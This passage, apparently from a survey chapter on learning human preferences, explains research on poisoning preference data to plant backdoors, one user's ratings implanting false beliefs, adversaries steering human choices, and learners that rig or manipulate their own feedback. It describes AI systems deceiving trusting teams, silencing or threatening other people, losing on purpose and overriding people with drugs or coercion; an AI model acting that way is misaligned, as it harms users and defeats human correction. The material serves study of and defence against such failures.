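Designers can have full strategyproofness if they accept that drawback. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that the designer already has a report of each person's preferences, and ask how to combine the reports. They prove that two rules are strategyproof and choose what everyone wants when everyone agrees. One picks a person at random and follows their preferences. The other holds a separate vote on each choice between two options that the system will face. The second rule is consistent with Gibbard's theorem because each vote has only two possible outcomes.

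Exaggerating is pointless in such a vote, because only the direction of each preference counts. But suppose three people prefer A by 0.1 each and two prefer B by 1 each. A wins, even though it is worth only 0.3 more in total to the majority and 2 less in total to the minority.

### How few corrupted comparisons are enough

People can often corrupt a model by tampering with only a small share of its training data. Many recent studies of preference poisoning use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether corrupted data could plant a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests. In the smallest of their models, which ranged from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers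 inside a neural network), reversing 2% of the comparisons was enough to make the backdoor work every time after DPO.

The older form of RLHF, which fits a reward function first, was harder to corrupt. Reversing 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect on its own. Developers usually train a model on example answers before they use comparisons. Corrupting only those examples also failed, because later training on clean comparisons suppressed the backdoor.

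Corrupting both stages was much more effective. With DPO, the backdoor worked every time after Sanderson and colleagues corrupted 0.5% of the examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests and 1% of the comparisons. With a separate reward function, corrupting 2% of those examples and 5% of the comparisons mostly worked in the larger models but not in the smallest one. A designer who tests each stage separately could wrongly conclude that both are safe.

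Systems that work with images are also vulnerable. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) corrupted about 2% of the comparisons used to train reward functions for image generators. They had six aims, such as making CEOs appear bald. Depending on the aim and the type of reward function, the corrupted reward functions scored the picture with the chosen feature higher in 88% to 100% of pairs. Image generators trained with these reward functions produced the feature up to 97% of the time.

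*DPOison-VL* (2026) describes a similar test on a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. After researchers corrupted 8% of the comparisons, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer about 80% of the time in one task. In most tasks, the effect was strong after two passes through the data and persisted through five.

These percentages are not general thresholds. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) corrupted 10% of the comparisons used for DPO to make a model express negative opinions about AI whenever the subject came up. The model learned to rank such answers higher, but this carried over only partly to the answers it wrote. DPO trains a model to prefer one answer to another, which doesn't necessarily make it likely to write the preferred one.

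### What a single user's ratings can do

The attackers in those studies could tamper with training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) instead considered a single ordinary user who can only type prompts and vote answers up or down. The researchers trained open models with about 7 billion parameters on a mixture of this user's votes and ordinary feedback. The models' general ability hardly changed, so a developer checking only standard test scores would not have noticed a problem.

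When 200 of the 2,000 ratings in a set came from the user, the model accepted false claims about an invented animal on 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 81%. When the researchers mixed 100 of the user's ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, the share for financial news still rose by 39 points, to 73%.

The user had much less influence on free text. When the model answered open questions about the animal or the news, it gave its original answers even if the user had supplied 40% of 5,000 ratings. When the user supplied half of 10,000 ratings, the model repeated the false claim 16% of the time. But after just 200 of the user's ratings on computer code, 60% of the model's programs contained a security weakness that the user had promoted. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can more easily strengthen something a model already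 does than teach it a new fact.

Most of these results come from a training method that uses separate votes for and against individual answers. When Hillel and colleagues used DPO instead, the false claims about the animal appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of free-text ones. They also trained only open models on the user's ratings, and companies may have safeguards that limit one user's influence on commercial models. The experiments are good evidence that ratings can change what a model treats as fact, but weak evidence that one user could do this to a leading chatbot.

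### Whether the share or the number matters

In the tests with false news, success depended mainly on how many corrupted ratings there were, and adding ordinary feedback did little to dilute them. This seems to conflict with theory. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a proof that an attacker who adds false comparisons needs a number that grows in proportion to the dataset. For DPO with a simple model that scores answers by a weighted sum of features, they also prove a minimum for an attacker who reverses existing comparisons:

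reversals needed ≥ G / (2β)

Here G measures how strongly the honest comparisons pull the model away from the behaviour the attacker wants. The number β is a setting in DPO that limits how much one comparison can pull, and is not the β of Boltzmann rationality. If G is 10 and β is 0.1, an attacker needs at least 50 reversals to get exactly the behaviour they want.

The theory and the experiments are compatible, because honest ratings raise G only if they go against what the attacker wants. Ten thousand honest ratings of recipes and essays contain almost no evidence against a false claim about share prices, so the attacker needs about as many false ratings as he would without them. Honest ratings of answers about share prices would cancel false ones, just as each real choice of coffee cancels a staged choice of tea. Attacks are therefore probably easiest on subjects that few people rate.

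A designer can also underestimate the danger by testing with an attack that reverses more comparisons than it needs to. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, show that different sets of reversed comparisons can produce the same reward function, so an attacker can choose a small set. This reduces the number of reversals most when the reward function has few features compared with the number of comparisons, which they say is usual in practice.

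### Defences and what they assume

| Defence | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Robust estimation, which limits the influence of suspect or powerful comparisons | The designer knows roughly how much of the data is false | There is more false data than expected, or the method discards useful honest data |
| Filtering out unreliable raters or comparisons | False feedback looks different from honest feedback | Deceivers pass the checks, or honest people with unusual views fail them |
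| Payments for honesty | Raters care enough about the money | Raters collude, or lying is worth more to them than the payment |
| Medians | Most raters are honest, and each has one account | Someone creates fake accounts |
| Automatically checked rewards | A program can recognise a good result | The check is flawed, or quality is a matter of judgement |

Robust versions of DPO are mostly designed for random mistakes, not deliberate ones. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) propose a defence against an attacker who deliberately reverses comparisons. The designer sets an upper limit on how many comparisons the attacker could have reversed, and removes that many, starting with those whose reversal would affect training most. The designer doesn't need to know which ones the attacker reversed. A gentler version keeps these comparisons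 but gives them less weight.

Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons and an attacker has reversed at most ten. Reversing any of the ten most influential comparisons shifts the total training signal by 0.2, and reversing any other shifts it by at most 0.05. Without a defence, the attacker can shift the average signal by up to 10 × 0.2 / 1,000, or 0.002. If the designer removes the ten most influential comparisons, the maximum shift falls to about 0.0005.

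But removing comparisons also changes the signal. Yang and colleagues prove a general limit on this change, which is 0.0025 here. The guaranteed total is therefore 0.003, which is worse than having no defence. The guarantee is worse whatever the numbers, because their limit on the change always includes the full effect of an undefended attack. The real change may be much smaller, and the defence helps when the remaining comparisons give nearly the same average signal as the full set. In their experiments, removal worked best when the attacker had concentrated on the most influential comparisons. The proofs apply only to simple models.

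Filtering often relies on questions with known answers. These catch careless raters, but a deceiver can answer them correctly and lie on the rest. They don't work at all against the method of Duan and colleagues, in which honest raters prefer the pictures that corrupt the reward function.

Consistency checks have a similar weakness, because a deceiver can give the same false answer every time. The checks can also change the result substantially. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that inconsistent answers often don't express a real preference. If so, removing them may be an improvement, but whoever sets the filter still has considerable power over what the model learns.

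Companies can't easily test anonymous users in advance. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing them pairs of answers, one from a stronger model, and judging their reliability by which answer they prefer. This should expose people who click at random, but it won't catch someone who rates most answers honestly and lies about a single subject.

Payments can give people a reason to report honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes proposals based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges people for the loss their reports cause others. If Ana lied about warmth, she would gain 0.25 and Ben would lose 0.5. She would have to pay that 0.5, so she would do better by telling the truth. The mechanism requires the designer to measure everyone's rewards in money, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real settings.

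Other schemes pay raters according to how their answers compare with other raters' answers. The designer doesn't need to know the right answer, but raters who agree on a false answer in advance may still be paid. A saboteur may also care more about doing damage than about being paid.

A median resists a few liars but not many fake accounts. If someone adds four accounts that report a weight of 5 to the five honest raters in the earlier example, the median rises from 0.3 to 0.5. With six, it rises to 5. The designer therefore has to check that each account belongs to a different person. Small groups of raters are especially vulnerable because an outsider needs fewer accounts to outnumber them.

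Developers can avoid relying on raters by having a program score a model's answers, for example by running its code or checking its arithmetic. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this leaves no comparisons to corrupt, though they mention one exception, in which outsiders control computers that generate some of the answers used in training. Automatic checks can also reward the wrong behaviour when nobody is trying to deceive the developers, as when Anthropic's login tasks rewarded models for guessing passwords. Such a program can't judge whether a letter of condolence is tactful, so developers still need people to rate such answers, and even a sincere rater can be fooled.

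## Outsiders who exploit a demonstrator's biases

An outsider can mislead a learner even when the person it observes is sincere and the record of their behaviour is accurate. People's choices depend partly on circumstances an outsider can control, such as when each option appears and what happened the last few times they picked it. The outsider can use these to exploit a predictable bias and steer the person toward a particular choice, which the learner then treats as evidence of what the person values.

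### Choosing the delivery date

Suppose an online shop sells boxes of tea and coffee, and a household assistant learns from a customer's orders. The customer values the tea at 10 and the coffee at 15, and discounts delayed rewards hyperbolically, with k = 1 and delay measured in days.

If the shop offers tea today or coffee tomorrow, the coffee feels worth only 7.5, so the customer takes the tea. If the shop delays both by ten days, the tea feels worth 0.91 and the coffee 1.25, so the customer takes the coffee.

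The table shows what three learners would conclude about the coffee if they already knew that the tea was worth 10 and that the customer made no random errors.

| Delivery | Customer's choice | Learner that ignores delay | Learner that assumes k = 0.2 | Learner that assumes k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea today, coffee tomorrow | Tea | Coffee is worth less than 10 | Less than 12 | Less than 20 |
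| Tea in 10 days, coffee in 11 | Coffee | Coffee is worth more than 10 | More than 10.7 | More than 10.9 |

The learner that ignores delay infers opposite rankings from the two offers. A shop that makes more money from tea can therefore teach it that the customer prefers tea, just by always offering tea a day sooner.

The learner that assumes k is 0.2 accounts for people's impatience but underestimates it. It correctly ranks coffee above tea if it sees both choices, but it estimates the coffee's value at between 10.7 and 12 when the true value is 15. If the customer also values hot chocolate at 13, this learner will wrongly rank hot chocolate above coffee. The two choices are consistent with a k of 0.2, so the designer can't tell from them that the assumption is wrong.

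The assistant could measure k if it chose the delivery dates itself. With tea available today, this customer would wait up to half a day for coffee. With tea ten days away, they would choose coffee if it came within 15.5 days. These limits give two equations:

value of coffee = 10 × (1 + 0.5k)

value of coffee = 10 × (1 + 15.5k) / (1 + 10k)

If the customer is impatient at all, the only solution is k = 1 with the coffee worth 15. But a shop that always offers tea today and coffee tomorrow never reveals either limit.

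The calculation also relies on simple choices between two prizes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that IRL generally can't infer enough about a hyperbolic discounter's reward function to identify the best course of action.

### Training a program to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, show that an outsider can exploit people's biases without first identifying them. They trained a small neural network on people's ordinary behaviour in a task until it could predict their next choice. Then they used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices, which was much faster than training it on people. Finally, they tested the adversary on new participants recruited online.

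In the first task, 157 people each made 100 choices between two squares and saw a smiley face when they earned a cent. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but participants saw a reward only if they picked the square that held it. They picked the target 70% of the time.

The adversary mostly put rewards on the target square when the participant was likely to pick it, and on the other square when the participant was unlikely to pick that one. Participants therefore rarely saw the rewards on the other square.

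The experiment didn't include a system that infers goals. But if people chose the target 70% of the time, a Boltzmann learner with β at 1 would infer that it was worth 0.85 more than the other square, although both held the same number of rewards. Logging the rewards people received wouldn't correct this, because those rewards also made the target look better. The learner would have to account for the rewards people missed, and for the fact that the adversary placed rewards according to what each person was likely to do.

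An adversary also needs a good model of human behaviour. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it got that algorithm to pick the target 73% of the time. When the same adversary was used against the network trained on human choices, the network picked the target only 58% of the time.

In the second task, people had to press a key for one shape and hold back for another, which appeared in 10% of 350 trials. The adversary controlled only when the rare shape appeared, and it received no information about the individual. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to slip. The 139 participants averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect is small, but it shows that an outsider can increase people's errors just by knowing when they typically make them.

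The third task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and chose how much to pass to a trustee. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the trustee chose how much of it to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to play the trustee and earn as much as possible. It returned a lot at first to win people's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned 273 units from its human partners, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*. It could have earned at most 600, if people had always passed on everything and got nothing back.

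A learner that saw only how much people invested might conclude that they were generous or enjoyed risk. The same method can also help people. A second adversary, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, left a smaller gap between them than a trustee that made random repayments.

### Later tests

A competition independently tested the task with two squares. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited researchers to submit methods for biasing people's choices under the same rules, with 25 rewards for each option. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning method and its results. The organisers recruited 3,521 people and assigned each to one method.

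The winners guessed that people like patterns and wrote a rule based on that guess, without training a model of human choice. The rule rewarded the target at regular intervals and broke the pattern whenever the person tried the other option. The 262 people who faced it picked the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the share that Dezfouli and colleagues achieved, so an outsider may need only one good guess about human psychology to steer people's choices.

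Following the pattern cost people money. Among participants who faced the winning rule, those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, and the others found 24.6. A learner that assumed people chose the target because they truly preferred it, and kept choosing it for them, would repeat the mistake.

These results probably overstate what an outsider could do in ordinary life. Participants had no reason to care about either option except the money, and knew nothing about the options beforehand. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier research on nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. After correction for unpublished failures, the average effect was only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for the winning rule. But an app that sees every choice and controls every reward resembles the experiment more than a shop that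 moves fruit to eye level does.

Some people are much easier to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) analysed choices in the same kinds of task as Dezfouli's first two. They found that people's habits before any steering predicted how susceptible they would be. The people who resisted, about 36%, had been close to indifferent between the options at the start. This finding could help a company protect vulnerable users, but a deceiver with access to past behaviour could use it to choose targets.

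An adversary can also exploit people's trust in its advice. In *Learning to Lie* (2026), teams of three people and an AI assistant answered trivia questions, and the people didn't know the assistant was working against them. The assistant learned how their trust in it changed, then used what it learned to harm the team's decisions. The attack worked both with a model of trust based on earlier research and with one fitted to data.

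AI systems that give feedback in place of people can also have exploitable biases. Zhang and colleagues repeated the two-option task with four language models, all since replaced by their developers. Adversaries raised the share of target choices from 30% to 68% for GPT-3.5, and to between 93% and 95% for GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Those three tended to settle on one option early and keep choosing it even when it stopped producing rewards. In the investment game, though, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 lost less than people did because they invested little. Susceptibility in one task is therefore a poor predictor of susceptibility in another.

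### Silencing another learner's teacher

An AI system working for one person may gain by interfering with what another person's AI learns. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, illustrate this with a game about making two types of vaccine. There are two teams, each with a person and an AI that has to learn that person's reward function:

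reward = θ × (number of type one) + (1 − θ) × (number of type two)

The number θ (theta), between 0 and 1, sets how much a person values type one. Each person says which type they prefer. Each AI then makes either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each, as in the paperclips and staples example. Every vaccine counts towards both people's rewards, whichever team makes it.

In an example with two people, here called Mia and Tom, Mia's AI can threaten to destroy all the vaccines, and Tom's best response is to give in and not reveal his preference. In a longer account with the same title, Ward (2022) has the AI poison the other person instead, so that they give no feedback.

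The formula shows why Mia can gain by silencing Tom. Suppose his tastes are unrelated to hers. If Tom's AI hears from him, it is equally likely to make 90 of Mia's preferred type or 90 of the other, which is worth 45 to her on average. If it hears nothing, its best option is to make 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her.

The incentive is stronger if Mia's AI knows that Mia and Tom disagree. Suppose θ is 0.8 for Mia and 0.3 for Tom. An AI that works for Tom and knows his θ makes 90 items of type two, worth 18 to Mia and 63 to Tom. If Mia's AI silences Tom, both get 50. Ward calls this a manipulation incentive, because Mia's AI gains by influencing Tom's action in a way that leaves him worse off.

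### Assuming that people want similar things

Ward and colleagues propose giving each AI a shared value prior, a starting assumption that different people have similar reward functions. What Tom says then also helps Mia's AI learn what Mia wants, so her AI has a reason to let him speak. In the vaccine game, this works if the AI assumes that the two values of θ differ by less than 1/18.

This threshold comes from comparing the two production plans. Ninety vaccines of type one are worth 90θ, and 50 of each are always worth 50, so making 90 of type one is better only if θ is above 5/9. By the same reasoning, making 90 of type two is better only if θ is below 4/9.

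Now suppose Mia says she prefers type one and Tom says he prefers type two. Her θ must be above 1/2 and his below it. If they differ by less than 1/18, neither value can be as far as 1/18 from 1/2:

Mia's θ < 1/2 + 1/18 = 5/9

Tom's θ > 1/2 − 1/18 = 4/9

Making 50 of each is therefore best for both of them, and Mia's AI can work this out only if it hears Tom disagree. With a looser assumption, disagreement wouldn't be enough to show that an even mix is best for both. If the values were 0.6 and 0.45, for example, Mia would get 54 from 90 vaccines of type one and only 50 from an even mix.

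The assumption makes silencing Tom less attractive in another way. If Mia's θ is 0.75, Tom's must be at least 0.69, so an honest answer from him will lead his AI to make 90 of type one, which are worth 67.5 to Mia. If his AI received no answer and made 50 of each type, she would get only 50.

Ward and colleagues list several weaknesses. The assumption may be false, and even if it is true, the AI may gain more from influencing someone than from learning from them. Some manipulation is also informative, because whether a person gives in to a threat reveals something about what they want. An AI that values what other people can tell it might interrogate them.

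In a comment on Ward's account, Rohin Shah objected that the protection is temporary at best. Once an AI has learned all it can about its own person's reward function, it no longer needs to hear from other people and can start to manipulate them. Shah was already wary of building in an assumption that might be false, and thought it particularly bad to do so for a temporary benefit.

Ward agreed that both problems were real and was unsure whether to endorse the shared value prior. He suggested keeping the AI uncertain for longer, for instance by modelling people as unsure of their own preferences or as changing their minds over time. He still thought an assumption that encourages cooperation was the right type of solution, and said he had struggled to think of a more robust one.

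Shah's objection is strongest when people want different things. If Mia and Tom have similar tastes, her AI has little reason to silence him even after it has learned exactly what she wants, because his AI will usually make what she would have chosen. But if their values are 0.8 and 0.3, silencing him raises her reward from 18 to 50. The shared value prior would have to keep her AI from ever learning that their values differ, and an AI that keeps a false belief about people is likely to make other mistakes.

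### When behaviour reveals nothing

Ward also proves that a person's behaviour can reveal nothing about their reward function if a manipulator can make them behave in any way it likes. The theorem assumes that the behaviour the manipulator picks doesn't depend on what the person wants.

Suppose a tea company makes all its customers order tea, whatever their tastes. Tea lovers and coffee lovers then place identical orders. The order is equally likely under every reward function, so by Bayes' rule the learner's estimate stays at its prior. In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the learner remains uncertain because it has no way to determine which of the person's choices are mistakes. Here, even a perfect model of human error wouldn't help, because the choices carry no information about the customers' tastes.

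Real manipulators rarely have this much power. In the two-option experiments, the best adversaries got people to pick the target about 70% of the time, and some people resisted. Ward notes that the loss of information may therefore be less extreme in practice.

A learner can also infer something about people's preferences if the manipulator treats people differently and the learner knows how. For instance, the tea company might leave keen coffee drinkers alone because they are too expensive to win over. An order for coffee would then be strong evidence that a person likes coffee, but an order for tea would be only weak evidence that they like tea.

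Ward adds that it is enough for the observer not to know whether the manipulation has happened. Taken literally, this is too strong, because suspicion weakens the evidence but doesn't remove it, as with a demonstrator who may be faking. Suppose a Boltzmann learner with β at 1 assigns a 50% chance that somebody is making a person pick tea every time. One choice of tea still raises its estimate that the person likes tea from 50% to 58%.

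## Learners that gain by influencing their teachers

In the vaccine game, Mia's AI gained by silencing someone who was teaching another AI. A learner can also gain by influencing its own teacher. If it pursues a reward function that it is still learning, the teacher's answers change how it scores its own actions. It may then score highest by getting the teacher to name an easy goal.

A designer can prevent this by collecting all the evidence before the learner starts to act. But people often notice that a reward function is faulty only when they see how a machine acts on it, so designers have good reason to keep asking for feedback, as Christiano and colleagues did while their simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

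### Which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with the example of a child who asks only one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever career that parent names. Banking is easier, so the child scores 10 with the banker's reward function and 1 with the doctor's.

| What the child knows | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Learning process |
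|---|---|---|---|
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, whatever the other would say | 50% banker, 50% doctor | 50% banker, 50% doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to favour either career | 50% banker, 50% doctor | The same answer as the mother's | Uninfluenceable |

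A learning process is riggable if the learner can push its expected result by its own actions. The child in the top row isn't really learning anything, because choosing a parent is the same as choosing a career. In an unriggable process, the expected result is the same for every policy, meaning every rule the learner could use to choose its actions:

expected result = Σ P(history | policy) × reward function learned from that history

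A history is the record of what the learner did and observed. In the middle row, the expected result is an even mix of the two reward functions, whichever parent the child asks.

In an uninfluenceable process, the reward function depends only on facts outside the learner's control:

P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | world) × P(world | history)

The sum covers all the worlds the learner considers possible, and the learner's actions can only help it find out which one it is in. The middle row fails this test because the parents disagree in some worlds. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor. Asking the mother would make the child certain that banking is right, and asking the father would make the child certain that medicine is right. Each would then have to be the right answer in the same world, which is a contradiction.

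### Losing on purpose

A riggable learner may choose an action that scores worse under every one of its possible reward functions. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions. A child who knows that the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor still asks the mother, because becoming a banker then scores 9, while becoming a doctor on the father's advice scores 1. Yet for either career, the child would score one point more by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learner with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. They also prove that any riggable process can lead to one if the designer replaces only its reward functions with suitable others.

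A learner can gain by influencing even an unriggable process. In another example, a coin decides whether a learner plays white or black at chess, and the learner normally gets a point if its own side wins. Before the coin lands, the learner can swap the rewards so that it gets the point if the other side wins. Whether or not it swaps, each reward function has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. The learner makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

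Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The converse is nearly true. Armstrong and colleagues show how to rewrite any unriggable process as an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, if the designer allows for enough possible worlds. The rewritten version can be odd. For the child in the middle row, the correct reward function in a world where both parents would say banker becomes 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward. The two versions lead to the same behaviour, so the rewritten chess player would still lose on purpose. A learner can therefore meet the formal definition of uninfluenceable and still behave badly if its designer has a strange idea of which facts determine the goal.

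### The parents on a map

Armstrong and colleagues also trained learners on a small map. The father is one square from the start, and the mother is two squares away in the other direction. Money to the north is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 to a doctor. Each turn reduces the total reward by 0.1. A learner that has asked nobody scores itself by the average of the two reward functions. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and compared a standard learner with a counterfactual learner, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if it asked her.

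| What the parents would say | What the standard learner does | Score it gives itself | True score | Counterfactual learner's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
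| The same answer, but the learner doesn't know which | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the standard learner walks to the mother for an answer it could already predict from its training. It can't count the full 10 points for the money until she answers, so it loses 0.4 points on an unnecessary trip.

In the second, worse failure, the standard learner avoids both parents because asking either would make it a doctor. As long as it doesn't ask, it can count half the banker's reward for the money, which is 5 points, and subtract 0.1 for the turn. Its true score is −0.1, because the money is worth nothing to a doctor.

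In the third row, the learner asks the father because he is closer, which saves two turns, or 0.2 points. It scores 5.2 when the parents agree. They disagree half the time, and the learner then pursues the wrong career and scores −0.3, so its true average is 2.45.

This last result depends on the researchers' decision that the mother is right. If they had chosen the father, asking him would have been correct and the true score would have been 5.2. The learner's avoidance of a question is stronger evidence of a fault, because both parents would have said doctor.

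### What someone would have said

The counterfactual learner is an example of a general remedy. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a reward function in an envelope. If the learner must maximise what someone wrote there an hour ago, it can't change the goal. If it must maximise what the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write in an easy goal. If it must maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the learner on, it has no reason to write anything, because a forged message is no evidence of what a person would have written.

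To apply this to any learning process, the designer picks a default policy and asks what the learner would have been taught if it had followed that policy:

P(reward function | world) = Σ P(history | default policy, world) × P(reward function | history)

The default on the map was to walk straight to the mother. This choice matters because if the default had been to walk straight to the money, no parent would have answered, and the learner would have been stuck with an even mix of the two careers.

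The learner also has to make a prediction that nobody can check, because it concerns a situation that never happens. After a year in someone's home, a household assistant would have to predict what that person would want if they had never owned one.

Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. The designer therefore has to decide many things in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. This is a serious drawback, since the reason for learning online was to let people correct mistakes nobody foresaw.

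A learner can still change a person even if it perfectly predicts what they would have wanted without its influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. Left alone, he never tries, so he keeps the ambition. An assistant that pursues what Derek would have wanted without its influence will persuade him to become a poet and to remain one. It gains nothing by altering his feedback, but it makes him miserable by pursuing an ambition he no longer has.

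### When a model of bias justifies taking control

A learner's human model can also give it a reason to take control of someone. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a learner that can either leave a person alone or override them, for example with drugs or coercive brain surgery. After an override, the person perfectly pursues a reward function that the learner has picked. The learner is almost sure that this isn't what the person wants. But it gives a small probability, ε (epsilon), to the idea that people really want whatever they pursue after an override. It gains by overriding the person if

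ε × E + (1 − ε) × S > A

Here E is the value of the new goal when the person pursues it perfectly, S is the value the true goal still yields after the override, and A is the value the true goal yields if the learner leaves the person alone.

Suppose ε is 1% and the learner picks an easy goal worth 1,000. The true goal is worth 10 without the override and 5 with it. The left side is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5, or 14.95, which is more than 10. The learner therefore overrides the person even though it assigns a 99% probability to making them worse off. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God even if his existence is improbable, because the possible reward is so large.

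The designer can prevent the wager by scaling every reward function so that the best achievable value is 10. The same override is then worth only 5.05, and no other goal can raise the left side above 10. A perfectly rational person already achieves 10, so the learner has nothing to gain.

But suppose the person achieves only 8, because they procrastinate. The learner can then keep the person's own goal and make them pursue it perfectly, which is worth 10. It would even gain by installing a different goal worth 10, as long as the person still achieved slightly less than 8 on their true goal. The more mistakes people make under the human model, the more the learner gains by taking over.

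Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding someone as putting them in a situation where their behaviour falls far short of the best possible under their own reward function. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that a learner overrides the procrastinator by leaving them alone, to the extent that they fall short, but not by turning them into someone who pursues their own goal flawlessly. The definition leaves out mental integrity and self-determination.

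A designer could try to include these in the reward function. If losing control of one's own choices subtracted 3 points, taking over the procrastinator's choices would be worth 7 points and leaving them alone would be worth 8, so the learner would leave them alone. But a learner that infers the size of this penalty from behaviour might interpret a person's attachment to independence as another bias.

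*When the AI closes a door it opens a window* answers the objection that a learner looking for someone's true reward function should never interfere with their feedback by arguing that people have no direct access to that function. The learner therefore needs a theory of how biased people express it, and if the theory classes a person's protests as bias, the learner can ignore them. An accurate theory is also dangerous, because it shows where a person is easy to influence. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a system can't learn people's values without also learning about irrationalities it could exploit.

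### Whether assistance games are safe from rigging

In an assistance game, the person's reward function is fixed before play starts and the learner is scored on it, so the learner should gain nothing by rigging what it learns. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, objected that these games assume a person who knows their own reward function and makes, at most, simple random errors. Real people are often unsure what they want, and drugs or threats can change what they say. A learner that assumes people are always rational could force someone to take heroin, hear them ask for more, and conclude that they like heroin when forced to take it.

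A commenter called jessicata replied with a calculation in which the learner starts with a 40% probability that a person likes heroin. The drug is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't, so giving it is worth −1 on average. The learner assumes that people's reports of whether they like heroin are correct 80% of the time, even after they have taken it. Giving the drug would therefore provide no extra information, and because its average value is negative, the learner has no reason to give it. The learner is wrong about what the person would say after taking heroin, but because of that mistake it can't plan to exploit the answer.

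The danger returns if the learner uses two contradictory models of the person. Suppose it uses one model to predict, correctly, that anyone who takes heroin will ask for more, but interprets requests using another model that still treats them as 80% reliable. It can then foresee that the person will ask for more and that this request will make it 73% confident that they like heroin. By its own scoring, giving them the drug is worth 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5, or about 2.3, while doing nothing is worth 0, so it gives them the drug.

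Jessicata knew of nobody who had proposed such a design, and Paul Christiano, who also commented, called it unusual. It looks less unusual after years of RLHF. A chatbot learns by trial and error what raters approve of, and its reward function counts their approval whether or not it is deserved. Carroll and colleagues explain chatbots' flattery in a similar way.

Armstrong answered that his two models, one for predicting behaviour and one for interpreting it, only seem to contradict each other. If reward functions can be arbitrarily detailed, there is one under which the person enjoys heroin only when a certain event occurs, which happens to be exactly when the machine forces heroin on them. Under that reward function, the person is always rational and the learner predicts their behaviour perfectly.

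Christiano thought no Bayesian learner with a single model would rig its feedback. If the model leaves out the effect of the learner's actions on what a person says, the learner won't act to change what they say, and if the model includes that effect, the learner won't treat the changed answer as good evidence. Armstrong said he hadn't seen a decent Bayesian proposal for learning values. Christiano partly agreed, because writing down how behaviour depends on preferences is very difficult.

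Christiano seems right about learners that treat preferences as fixed and have a sensible human model. In Armstrong's example, a sensible model has to start by assigning a very low probability to the possibility that people enjoy heroin only when someone forces it on them. The learner can't infer this from behaviour, for the same reason that it can't infer from behaviour which choices are mistakes.

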